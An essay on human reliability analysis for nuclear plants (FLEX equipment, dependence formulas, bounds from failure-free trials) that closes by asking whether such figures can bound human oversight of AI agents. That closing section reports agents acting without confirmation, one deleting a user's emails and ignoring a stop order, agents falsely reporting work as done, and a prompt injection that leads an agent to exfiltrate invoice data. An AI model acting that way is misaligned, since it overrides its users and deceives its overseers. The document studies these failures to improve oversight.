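Regulators and industry had been arguing about the numbers for several years. An industry proposal for a simplified way to credit FLEX started from a human error probability of 0.1. NRC staff commented in December 2015 that the human reliability part did not seem adequately justified, even for limited uses. In *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA*, a presentation for EPRI, Presley (2017) acknowledged that existing methods might not apply to all the actions involved and that data on equipment failures were extremely limited. EPRI published guidance on the human reliability part in November 2018.

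The NRC then had its own analysts and industry analysts apply IDHEAS-ECA to three accidents, after visits to two plants. Cooper and Franklin (2020) report in the second volume of *Applying HRA to FLEX* that the estimates were generally within a factor of ten of one another, with a few outliers. The analysts found the estimates credible. But the NRC had used the expert panel's estimates as a benchmark for IDHEAS-ECA, so agreement between the method and expert opinion is weak evidence that either is right.

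Plants had already timed their FLEX actions to show that they were possible, but Cooper and Franklin warn that analysts can't always use those times directly. Some include work on every reactor at a site, while most risk assessments cover one reactor at a time. A plant may also have timed its staff against a cautious deadline that differs from the time of core damage, and the deadline in the risk assessment may be much earlier. For a plant to get credit for FLEX equipment in an ordinary accident, its emergency procedures must make clear when operators should deploy it.

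By 2020 the NRC had added FLEX to all its standard plant models. In *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*, Montecalvo (2020) told an industry meeting that the agency had already granted some credit but needed data to make decisions efficiently. An NRC audit that closed in May of that year examined a database of FLEX equipment failures that reactor owners had collected. Such a database can help estimate the probability of equipment failures, such as a pump not starting, but not of human errors such as connecting the pump to the wrong pipe.

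### A Korean estimate of the delay

A Korean method concentrates on lateness, which the American panel left out. In *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis*, Suh, Kim and Park (2020) treat both the time required and the time available as distributions. The time required has four parts: the support centre's diagnosis and decision, the transport and installation of portable equipment, the action, and a check that it has worked.

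Suh and colleagues applied the method to a scenario in which a Korean reactor loses its cooling water system and cannot remove heat through its steam generators. Portable pumps must inject water before the molten core breaks through the reactor vessel. Five people worked through the decisions in a table-top exercise, and plant drills supplied the times for moving and installing the pumps. Plant simulations and engineering judgement supplied the other times, each as a single value.

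To find the time available, they ran 80 simulations with different assumptions about how the core melts. The results do not give one deadline. The later injection starts, the more of the simulated vessels fail, and Suh and colleagues fitted this curve:

P(vessel fails) = 0.0337 × exp(0.0114t)

Here t is the number of minutes from the start of the severe-accident guidelines to the start of injection. The probability is about 0.13 at two hours, 0.26 at three hours and 0.52 at four hours, and it reaches 1 just before five hours. A plan that allows four hours would therefore lose about half the vessels even if everyone finished exactly on schedule.

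The method then combines this curve with the spread of completion times. The second column of results uses a sigma of 0.57 from EPRI's simulator experiments instead of the spread from the table-top exercise.

| How the response unfolds | Failure probability | With EPRI's sigma |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps are ready, and staff follow the guidelines in order | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| The pumps arrive later, and staff follow the guidelines in order | 0.42 | 0.53 |
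| The pumps arrive later, and staff lower the reactor pressure while they wait | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The order of the work matters more than having the pumps ready. In the last row, staff do not spend time injecting water into the steam generators and confirming the effect, so they can put water into the reactor sooner.

When Suh and colleagues used a single value for the time available, nearly every failure probability came out close to 1. They consider their lower figures more realistic, and the simulations give a physical reason for this, since some vessels survive late injection. But Suh and colleagues also argue that a value near 1 would affect the risk model too much, which is not evidence that the true value is lower.

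The estimates also leave out much of what went wrong at Fukushima. Suh and colleagues excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, assumed that instruments and communications worked, and allowed about two hours for the emergency staff to arrive and get ready. Participants said they felt less stress than they would in a real accident. In the most favourable arrangement, adding high stress, poor training and a very poor control interface roughly quadruples the median response time and raises the failure probability from 0.13 to 0.99.

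### One portable system for two small reactors

Small modular reactors should need less help from operators, because many rely on passive cooling that works without pumps. But if the passive systems fail, several reactors may need the same portable equipment. Grinberg and colleagues modelled this for a hypothetical site where operators run two small reactors from one control room. In their scenario, both reactors lose cooling, and the only portable water supply can serve just one.

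The operators of each reactor must ask for the equipment, the head of the control room must pass on the request, the support centre must choose a reactor, and a field crew must make the connection. Using SPAR-H, Grinberg and colleagues assigned an error probability of 0.42 to each decision and 0.49 to the connection. Both reactors suffered core damage in 90 of 100 simulated accidents. In the other ten, the crew saved one reactor, which was the most anyone could have saved.

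| Where the response failed | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|
| Head of the control room | 36 |
| Support centre | 23 |
| Operators of both reactors | 18 |
| Field crew | 11 |
| The equipment itself | 2 |

Equipment caused only two of the 90 failures, although its assumed failure probability was 0.1. But the human error figures depend heavily on Grinberg and colleagues' decision to rate the time for every action as barely adequate, even though they expect small reactors to give people more time. Under SPAR-H's rules, rating the time as nominal would lower each human error probability to about 0.18, including an allowance for the links between actions. The crew would then save one reactor in nearly half the simulated accidents.

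Grinberg and colleagues present the model as a design aid, and its structure is probably more useful than its numbers. Unlike better training at the support centre, a second portable system could make it possible to save both reactors and would remove the need to choose between them.

### Do hours of available time make failure unlikely?

Many of these actions have deadlines hours away, compared with the 15 minutes for diagnosis in the 30-minute case. With more time, people can correct mistakes, help can arrive, and some needs become obvious. The panel expected staff to notice that a water tank was emptying many hours before it ran out, so some members thought the decision to refill it should be very reliable.

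However, the time helps only if someone decides to use it. Suppose a plant's batteries last four hours, deploying a generator takes a median of two hours, and crews' times have a sigma of 0.28, the NRC's default. The table gives the probability that the generator comes too late, depending on when staff decide to deploy it and how long the batteries really last.

| Decision made after | Batteries last 4 hours | Batteries last 3 hours |
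|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 1 hour | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Operators who take the full hour to decide still have a good chance of acting in time if the batteries last as long as expected, but only an even chance if the batteries fail an hour early. The sigma is also probably too low, because it comes from control room work, and times vary more outside the control room.

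Suh and colleagues found a similar effect when they considered a support centre that was slow to realise an instrument had failed. With the pumps ready and the first guideline taking 50 minutes to carry out, the failure probability was 0.27. It rose to 0.59 at two hours and 0.99 at three. When staff did not wait for the first guideline to finish, the same delays made no difference.

The panel heard that plants typically switch from installed to portable equipment after four to eight hours, but that some may have only 15 minutes before the switch and others as long as 12 hours. There may be no additional staff for roughly the first six hours, so the people on site have to divide their time among several urgent jobs.

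The panel's experts assumed adequate time and still gave an average of 0.51, which is a reason to doubt that long windows are enough. More hours would not supply a missing connector or make an unfamiliar guideline clearer. The experts may have underestimated the chance that a crew with extra time could work around such problems, but the crew would have to notice the problem early enough.

### What drills can and cannot supply

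Drills have shown that trained staff can deploy the equipment, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably an average crew would do so years later. The panel noted that plants had validated FLEX with freshly trained "A teams". One expert had seen staff take hours to get a pump running in a test, partly because they were unsure whether it needed priming. At another plant, starting the pumps took half a day. Staff at a third needed help from the manufacturer's representative to start a gas turbine that had been on the site for decades.

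These are anecdotes, and nobody recorded how many other drills went smoothly. Plants repeat the training only every few years and had no system for collecting error rates from it, so Xing and colleagues expected that gathering enough data would take years. Korean drills provide times for transport and installation, but each drill tests only one task, so they don't show what happens when the same four people have to do all the tasks.

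The panel declined to give a central estimate for two actions: clearing debris after a flood or storm, and reconnecting equipment if outside power returned while workers were still disconnecting it to save the batteries. Turning equipment back on in the wrong order could cause major damage, and no procedure could cover every state the plant might be in. For both actions, the panel recommended a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which treats every probability of failure as equally likely.

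## Can an estimate serve as an upper limit on human failure?

The expert panel's uniform distribution for clearing debris has a mean of 0.5 and a 95th percentile of 0.95. An analyst who wants the expected risk would use 0.5, but a designer who has to guarantee a maximum failure rate would need a figure close to 0.95. Most human error probabilities have narrower distributions, but it is still a mistake, and an easy one, to quote their expected values as upper limits.

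### Estimates, screening values and limits

A best estimate is what the analyst expects on average, normally the mean. Best estimates can be too low for some actions and too high for others without doing much harm, provided the errors roughly cancel across the risk assessment. To justify a best estimate, an analyst needs data from similar situations or a method whose earlier estimates were about right on average.

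A screening value is deliberately high. Kelly and Boring suggest 0.5, for example. If the calculated risk hardly changes when the crew is assumed to fail half the time, the action needs no further study. For several actions in the same accident sequence, they say the combined screening value should be at least 0.05. A screening value has to exceed the true probability of failure in nearly every case, or an important action could drop out of the analysis. Analysts could test whether screening values are high enough on a sample of actions with known failure rates.

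An upper limit is a claim, made with a stated confidence, that the true probability of failure is no higher than a given figure for a defined set of situations. Supporting that claim requires either enough trials or an argument that covers every way of failing.

The "upper bound" in HRA tables is weaker than a true upper limit, because it reflects only how unsure the specialists felt. If they overlooked a cause of failure, the bound omits it. In the US study, many teams underestimated the difficulty of the pump-cooling accident that all four crews failed to handle. THERP's upper bound of 0.3 for the 30-minute case may likewise be too low, even though it looks cautious.

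### How many clean trials does a limit need?

If crews fail with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5 percent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure probability were above the upper limit, a run of n trials with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. When n is more than about 20, the limit is close to 3/n.

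| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.19 |
| 29 | 0.10 |
| 59 | 0.05 |
| 299 | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |
| 29,956 | 0.0001 |

The Korean regulator's study of diagnosis errors included 14 Halden crews. Even no failures among 14 crews would be compatible with a failure probability of almost 0.20. If one crew fails, the upper limit rises to 0.30. A single failure also raises the number of trials needed to support a limit of 0.01 from 299 to 473.

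A plant with six crews that each rehearse an accident once a year would need about 50 years to collect 299 trials. Fifty similar plants could collect them in one year, but the limit would then apply only to their average, and crews at a plant with a confusing control panel could fail much more often.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 12 crews each rehearse the same accident 25 times and never fail. That makes 300 trials, and the formula gives a limit of 0.01. But if a crew that understands the accident always succeeds and a crew that misunderstands it always fails, the exercise amounts to only 12 independent trials, and the limit is 0.22. Real crews are somewhere between these extremes, so the proper limit is between 0.01 and 0.22.

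A more serious problem is that the trials have to resemble the real event. Suppose 5 percent of real accidents include something that no trial included, such as a failed instrument or a crew member who is elsewhere. If nobody knows how crews would do in those accidents, a cautious analyst has to assume that they fail. After 299 clean trials, the upper limit for real accidents is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06.

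More trials of the same kind could not bring the upper limit below 0.05. To lower it, the analyst would have to vary the trials or find evidence that the untested conditions are rarer than 5 percent.

Some decisions need only a modest limit. In the earlier example of a fault combined with failed automatic protection, the plant depends on its crew once in 10,000 years. If the plant's target is damage no more than once in 100,000 years, the crew may fail up to one time in ten, and 29 realistic trials without a failure would support that limit. If the target is once in a million years, the crew may fail only one time in a hundred, which again requires 299 trials without a failure.

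### Two checks that fail together

Adding a second person's check can lower the estimated probability of failure, but the two probabilities can be multiplied only if the checks are independent. If each check fails with a probability of 0.01, multiplying them gives 0.0001, and each check needs only 299 trials instead of the 30,000 needed to show 0.0001 directly. A colleague who reads the same faulty gauge will probably make the same mistake, so those two checks are not independent.

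THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. In the table, k is the probability that the second check would fail on its own.

| Level of dependence | Probability that the second check fails, given that the first has failed | Value for k = 0.01 | Both checks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
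| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Each formula is a weighted average of k and 1. The weight on 1 is 5 percent for low dependence, about 14 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high. Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely as it would be under independence. When dependence is high, a more reliable second checker hardly helps, because most of the 0.505 comes from the dependence between the two people. If every extra checker were highly dependent on the one before, it would take seven to match one independent checker.

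SPAR-H uses the same formulas, and its worksheet gives a rule for choosing the level of dependence. If the same crew performs two tasks close together in time and in the same place, dependence is complete. In the 30-minute case, having a crew member at the next desk check a colleague's diagnosis would therefore not lower the estimated probability of failure.

The formulas can only raise the probability of a second failure, but Kelly and Boring mention that one failure can also set off an audible signal that makes people more careful with the next task. Herberger and Boring object that THERP's levels do not consistently cover the range of possible dependence. THERP has no level between zero and 5 percent, for instance, although choosing one instead of the other changes the result sixfold in the example above.

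No one measured the weights either. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt at a revision, using records of student operators raising the power of a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent. They estimated weights between 20 and 100 percent for eight pairs of actions. If those figures applied to trained crews, THERP's low and moderate levels would understate dependence considerably.

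The estimates rest on very little data, though. One of the two estimates of 100 percent comes from a single student who failed the first action and then the second. That one case is compatible with any conditional failure probability from 0.05 upwards. All eight pairs had at least one double failure, so the estimates leave out any pairs that never failed together, which would have lowered them.

Yang and Park also assumed that, without dependence, each second action would fail one time in a thousand, which is SPAR-H's base value for actions. But the students failed the first action of each pair in 6 to 33 percent of trials. For one pair, students failed the second action in a quarter of the trials in which they had failed the first, and Yang and Park calculated a weight of 25 percent. If students would have failed the second action 20 percent of the time without dependence, the weight would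 be about 6 percent. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and are adding more data.

### Modelling the shared cause

A THERP analyst first estimates each failure separately and then corrects for dependence, whereas newer methods start from what the failures have in common.

EPRI published one of these, Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms, in 2025. The traditional approach searches the risk model for combinations of human failures and can find tens of thousands to evaluate, according to *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026). In the new method, the analyst groups the actions that serve one purpose and briefly describes how a single misunderstanding could make them all fail. The analyst then adds that shared failure to the risk model as a separate event, much as risk assessments already treat a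 common cause that disables several pumps.

Their example concerns the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps, which need constant cooling. Seven operator actions help protect the seals, with time windows of 10 to 30 minutes and failure probabilities from 0.0006 to 0.035. Multiplying the seven probabilities as if the failures were independent gives about 1 in 7 quadrillion, which is too low to be credible.

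The analyst can find a better figure in two ways. If the actions are similar enough, the analyst can take the lowest probability of a thinking failure in the group, here 0.00014. Otherwise, the analyst can go through the possible shared causes, such as a common instrument or a procedure step that everyone relies on. Thornsbury and colleagues found none that mattered for the seals, because several alarms and procedures would point the crew to the problem. Even then, the analyst has to allow for a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem, using 0.0005 if there is less than an hour to recover, as with the seals, and 0.00005 if there is more.

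That figure is far more believable than the product, but it also rests on judgement. Thornsbury and colleagues began with 0.00001, a minimum from earlier EPRI guidance. They raised it by a factor of five because the uncertainty is large, and by another factor of ten for short accidents because extra staff may not arrive in time. They also mention a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in which seal cooling went unattended, which shows that the failure can happen but is not enough to establish a rate.

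A peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaw in the method, but the reviewers wanted more documentation of how analysts identify the groups and more testing for hazards such as earthquakes. According to slides on the method (EPRI, 2026), even the finished model keeps a separate event for dependence from unknown causes. An analyst who has modelled every shared cause he can think of must therefore still add a number for any he has missed.

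In the NRC's newer dependence model, analysts work out how the first failure changes the conditions for later actions. They can skip the detailed steps if two failures are independent or completely dependent.

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use a network of probabilities to represent shared conditions. If a crew garbles a message, for example, the analyst has more reason to think the crew is stressed or working badly as a team, either of which would make another error more likely.

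They apply this to a station blackout, in which a plant has lost all its AC power and three operators must follow a procedure and then open steam relief valves by hand. Cheng and colleagues assume that the operators communicate well while following the procedure. This slightly lowers the probability of operating the wrong component when they turn the valves, from 0.000457 to 0.000447.

The true change is even smaller. Cheng and colleagues divide by 1, but Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability that communication succeeds, which is about 0.987. With this correction, the probability of degraded teamwork falls from 0.438 to 0.436, instead of the 0.430 they report.

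The example also leaves out the case that matters for an upper limit, in which the first task fails. The published table allows part of that calculation. If the operators miscommunicated, the probability that stress was impairing them would rise from 0.33 to 0.79, and the probability of degraded teamwork from 0.44 to 0.60. A failure thus changes the estimates much more than a success does, because success was already likely. The network makes each assumption easy to trace, but someone still has to supply the probabilities that link stress to errors.

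### Limits set by convention

Because trials are scarce and dependence is hard to estimate, several industries limit the reliability that analysts may claim for a human action in a safety argument.

The strictest rules give no credit for operator action in the first minutes. The American nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that designers must allow before they rely on an operator, and some countries use a flat 30 minutes. If the plant needs a response sooner, the designer has to automate it. These rules exist because people know least at the start and need time to understand what has happened. In the 30-minute case, the crew would have to finish before such a period ended, so designers would have to treat the crew's failure as certain in the safety argument.

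The process industries allow somewhat more. In layer of protection analysis, a simple way of counting safeguards, analysts normally credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1. The limit fits with IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in these industries. Even a reliable operator can respond only if the alarm sounds, and alarms usually come through the ordinary control system, for which the standard allows no more than a tenfold reduction unless it meets the requirements for a safety system.

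Other conventions set a floor below which an estimate may not go. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) reviews several of them. NARA's "human performance limiting values" vary with conditions and allow for what analysts cannot foresee. MERMOS, a French method, adds a residual probability of 0.00001 to 0.0001 for scenarios nobody has imagined.

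The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* suggests that the combined probability of several human failures in one accident sequence should be no less than about 0.00001, because analysts can hardly rule out unmodelled events that would affect several actions, even a heart attack. EPRI thinks the NRC may have meant this figure as a prompt to look again for dependence between the failures, but many people have read it as an absolute minimum.

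EPRI proposed its own floors for a single, simple action:

| Conditions | Lowest probability |
|---|---|
| Time is short, or something may distract the crew | 0.0001 |
| Familiar action, plenty of time to correct mistakes, low workload | 0.00001 |
| The same, with very ample time and many signs that action is needed | 0.000001 |

For combinations of failures, it proposed a minimum probability of 0.00001 when dependence between the failures is low and 0.000001 when dependence is very low. It set no minimum for failures that are truly independent.

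EPRI chose 0.0001 because it is somewhat lower than the typical failure probability of equipment. At that level, human failure still registers in the risk model's results but doesn't outweigh equipment failure. This is a sensible reason for choosing a number, but it isn't based on how often people fail. EPRI acknowledges that none of the existing approaches rests on objective evidence.

EPRI surveyed American utilities and received seven responses from six of them. Some set no minimum probability for combined failures. Others used minimums between 0.0000005 and 0.00001, and one only ran extra calculations when a combined probability fell below 0.00000001. Minimums for single actions rarely mattered, because the usual methods seldom gave such low values.

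A floor that is too high can also distort decisions. EPRI reports that the 0.00001 minimum pushed some NRC inspection findings from the very low risk category into the next one up. The minimum also gives plant managers nothing to fix, since it stands for causes that nobody has identified. EPRI suggests instead raising the human error probability until the decision changes, then considering whether a value that high is plausible. If it is not, the exact number does not matter to the decision.

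None of these floors is an upper limit on failure. A floor of 0.0001 prevents an analyst from claiming 0.000001, but the true probability could still be 0.05. The tenfold rule for alarms is safer because it allows so little credit, but 0.1 can also be too low. For the 30-minute case, some of the earlier estimates were above 0.3, and the FLEX panel put the probability of failing to declare an extended loss of power on a fine day at 0.31. The only rule that can never understate the probability is one that assumes certain failure, which means taking no credit for the human action.

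### Does a person have an error probability?

Some critics doubt that human error has a stable probability that could be given a limit. Ed Dougherty, a reliability analyst, argued in the early 1990s that methods of THERP's generation paid too little attention to context. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who developed his own method, has argued that a human error probability means little when separated from the conditions in which people work. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats operators' mistakes as products of the system they work in and rejects the comparison with random component failures.

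The argument starts from the premise that trained people seldom skip a vital step for no reason. They fail when the instruments mislead them, the procedure does not fit or two goals conflict. ATHEANA, one of the methods in the US study, builds on this premise, and its analysts search for what Kelly and Boring call "error-forcing contexts". If the critics are right, the probability of failure depends mostly on how often the plant produces such contexts.

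Suppose again that the instruments mislead the crew in 1 accident out of 100, and that it then fails with a probability of 0.9. In the other 99 the probability is 0.001. The average is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01.

The 0.01 chance of failure is an average, and no crew ever faces a situation in which its own chance is 0.01. If poor maintenance doubled the number of misleading instruments, the average would rise to 0.019 even though the operators were just as skilled. A simulator programme that used only working instruments would give a rate of 0.001, and thousands of such trials would not reveal that this was too low.

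The same example shows why dependence is so hard to capture with a general rule. If a second check has the same two probabilities and the checkers never influence each other, both checks fail in about 0.8 percent of accidents, because they share the misleading instruments. Once the first check has failed, the second fails with a probability of 0.81, well above the 0.505 that THERP gives for high dependence. Yet in the 99 accidents with good instruments, the two checks are independent.

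Defenders of human reliability analysis can accept that error rates depend on context. A pump's failure rate also depends on maintenance and operating conditions, and engineers still use an average. Such an average is a legitimate probability if the analyst defines the contexts and knows roughly how common they are. But engineers have records of thousands of pumps, and hardly any records of how often accidents involve misleading instrument readings.

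They can also answer that people have to make decisions anyway. Kelly and Boring's reasons for calculating a number include setting priorities for improvements, comparing designs and judging the size of an effect. For these purposes the figures need only be right relative to one another. If an analyst finds that a new display halves the probability of a failed diagnosis, the display is probably worth having whether the original value was 0.02 or 0.2. The US study gives this reply some support, since most teams ranked the actions by difficulty fairly well.

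But rankings can also depend on the method. At the Goesgen plant, changing the diagnosis model moved one slow action from the middle of the ranking to near the top. And relative figures are not enough when a regulator compares total risk with a fixed limit, or when a designer must choose between relying on an operator and installing another automatic valve. The valve's failure probability is absolute, so the operator's must be too if the designer is to compare them.

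If the critics are right about context, a true upper limit requires evidence of how rare misleading situations are, as well as how well crews perform in ordinary ones. Plants could collect some of that evidence without an emergency by recording how often instruments fail, alarms give false readings, and procedures don't match the equipment.

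## Can these numbers bound the reliability of people who take over from an AI system?

Developers of AI systems often rely on a person as the last safeguard. When the system meets a situation it can't handle safely, it stops or asks for help, and a person decides what to do before any harm occurs. The assumption is that the remaining risk is no greater than the probability that the person errs. An analyst might take THERP's error probability of 0.03 for the diagnosis in the 30-minute case and claim that the AI system and its overseer together fail at most 3 percent of the time.

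Many AI systems already depend on a person who can take over. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as a browser or a file system to carry out multi-step tasks. Of these agents, 68 percent run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74 percent rely mainly on human evaluation.

### Guarantees that depend on a mentor

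*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the argument precise by defining an idealised agent that learns from rewards and assumes the worst when it is unsure. The agent considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes more. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

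Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a human. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor would do, and the mentor chooses the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking falls towards zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before, such as a particular catastrophe, as long as recognising it does not take too much computation. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

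1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the probability the agent initially gave the true model of the world, and c is a positive constant that depends on the event. A more pessimistic agent, with β closer to 1, is therefore safer.

The theorem doesn't cover steps at which the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's behaviour is among the countable set of policies the agent considers, so the theorem holds even if the mentor is careless. To conclude that the catastrophe will probably never happen, one must also trust the mentor not to cause it, and justifying that trust would require a human error probability.

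The mentor in the theorem also has an easier job than most human overseers. He only has to act safely himself, whereas a person who approves an agent's proposals has to recognise danger in them. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if he would never take those actions himself.

The mentor also faces no deadline, because the next step begins only after he has chosen. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a related guarantee that also sets the mentor no deadline. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and sees the mentor's choice before it has to act. The mentor may be imperfect, because Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's losses against what the mentor would have achieved. They suggest backup drivers in autonomous vehicles as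 one application, but a car keeps moving while the driver works out what is wrong.

Even a small error probability adds up over many requests. In the guarantee that Plaut and colleagues prove, requests become rarer over time, but their total number can keep growing. Suppose the total grows as the square root of the number of steps, so a million steps bring 1,000 requests. If the mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an irreversible mistake on each request, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 63 percent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) adds that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and studies an agent that may abstain from acting instead.

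### When no usable request arrives

A human error probability applies only once a person has received a request he can use. Let s be the share of dangerous situations in which this doesn't happen, because the AI system does not ask, asks too late or gives a misleading account. Let h be the probability that the person fails after a usable request. Then

failure = s + (1 − s)h.

| s | h | Failure |
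|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.224 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.127 |

With s at 0.2, even a perfect overseer would reduce the failure probability only from 0.224 to 0.2. Halving s would reduce it to 0.127. The formula slightly overestimates the failure probability, since someone might notice the danger without a request, but an upper limit on h alone does not set one for the failure probability.

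Nobody has a general figure for s, but there are examples of agents that should have asked and did not. *EA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with imperfect instructions. In one task, the right purchase of camping gear depended on whether to count supplies a friend had promised. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ignored the promise and ordered four sleeping pads without asking. Another model charged a payment card without confirming it was the right one. Both models passed the same tasks when given full instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

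Developers can lower s by making the system ask more often, but this can raise h. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a program that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers 500. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so the program that asks more often can be less safe. Suppose h starts at 0.03 and extra requests reduce s from 0.2 to 0.05. The overall probability of failure, initially 0.224, falls only if h stays below about 0.18. If h rises to 0.25, the overall probability rises to 0.29.

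### Do the conditions behind the estimate hold?

The 0.03 for the 30-minute case applies to a trained crew with a defined action, a rehearsed procedure and a known deadline. The crew can also trust its alarm, which the cause of the fault has not affected. Few of these conditions hold when an agent does open-ended work, such as managing someone's email or writing software.

An analyst can define the crew's action in advance, such as starting a pump within 25 minutes. An agent usually asks for approval, and the right answer may depend on facts that the request leaves out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor.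 The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, so only someone who knows the file's history would refuse.

Sometimes the user has not settled what success means. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people working with a browser agent often changed their idea of a correct result as the agent worked.

In a plant, the cue normally comes from an instrument. With an AI agent, the cue is often the agent's own account of its work, which may be false. One participant in that study believed an agent's log entry saying it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) warns users of coding agents to expect that an agent will report faulty work as complete and then build on it, and advises them to run the work before making the next request. An agent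 can also claim to have asked for help when it has not. *Empty Commitments* (2026) includes an instruction for agents never to say that a case has gone to a human unless the system has confirmed it.

Control room crews also rehearse written procedures for many kinds of accident. No such procedure exists for an error that nobody anticipated, so a reviewer has to rely on generic checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault.

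Training is easier to provide, at least for an organisation that employs specialist reviewers. But *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) points out that people have to keep updating their skills if the AI system keeps changing. They may also lose the skills needed for tasks the system has taken over. An ordinary user who gives an agent access to his email probably has no training.

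There can be less time pressure than in the 30-minute case. If an agent can pause safely, a slow answer only causes delay, and P_t, the probability of running out of time, no longer matters. If harm continues during the pause, there is a deadline, but often nobody has calculated it. Answering quickly is also not enough. TinyFish's *The Intervention Horizon as a Design Parameter* reports that in a driving simulator, people who had been reading or watching video took back the wheel as fast as people who had been watching the road, but then steered worse.

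Finally, a single misunderstanding can lead an AI agent to choose the wrong action and also keep it from recognizing that it should ask a person, whereas a broken pipe usually leaves the pressure gauge working. Attackers can exploit this weakness too, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes possible attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them summaries that look harmless.

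A separate monitor can make the cue more independent. Hossain and colleagues built one that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's description of it. It detected 89 percent of 120 violations before they happened. If s is the 11 percent it missed, and h is the 24 percent of unsafe requests that people approved with the best display, the failure probability is about 0.32. This figure is rough because people might refuse some of the actions that the monitor misses. When the monitor blocked actions automatically, the share of cases in which one agent caused unsafe effects fell from 43 to 5 percent.

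AI systems in a control room can meet more of the conditions. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a display that gives trained operators several possible diagnoses with the reasons for each. It also shows the matching procedures, whether the instruments seem reliable and how long the crew has before the reactor shuts down. An estimate from human reliability analysis would be more credible there. However, Cho and Lee don't report a test with operators, and they warn that models like theirs may behave unpredictably outside their training data.

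### How often do people approve the wrong action?

Recent experiments measure something close to h directly. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 proposed actions, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
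| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

In Yan's study, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of those seven and took about 8 seconds per decision.

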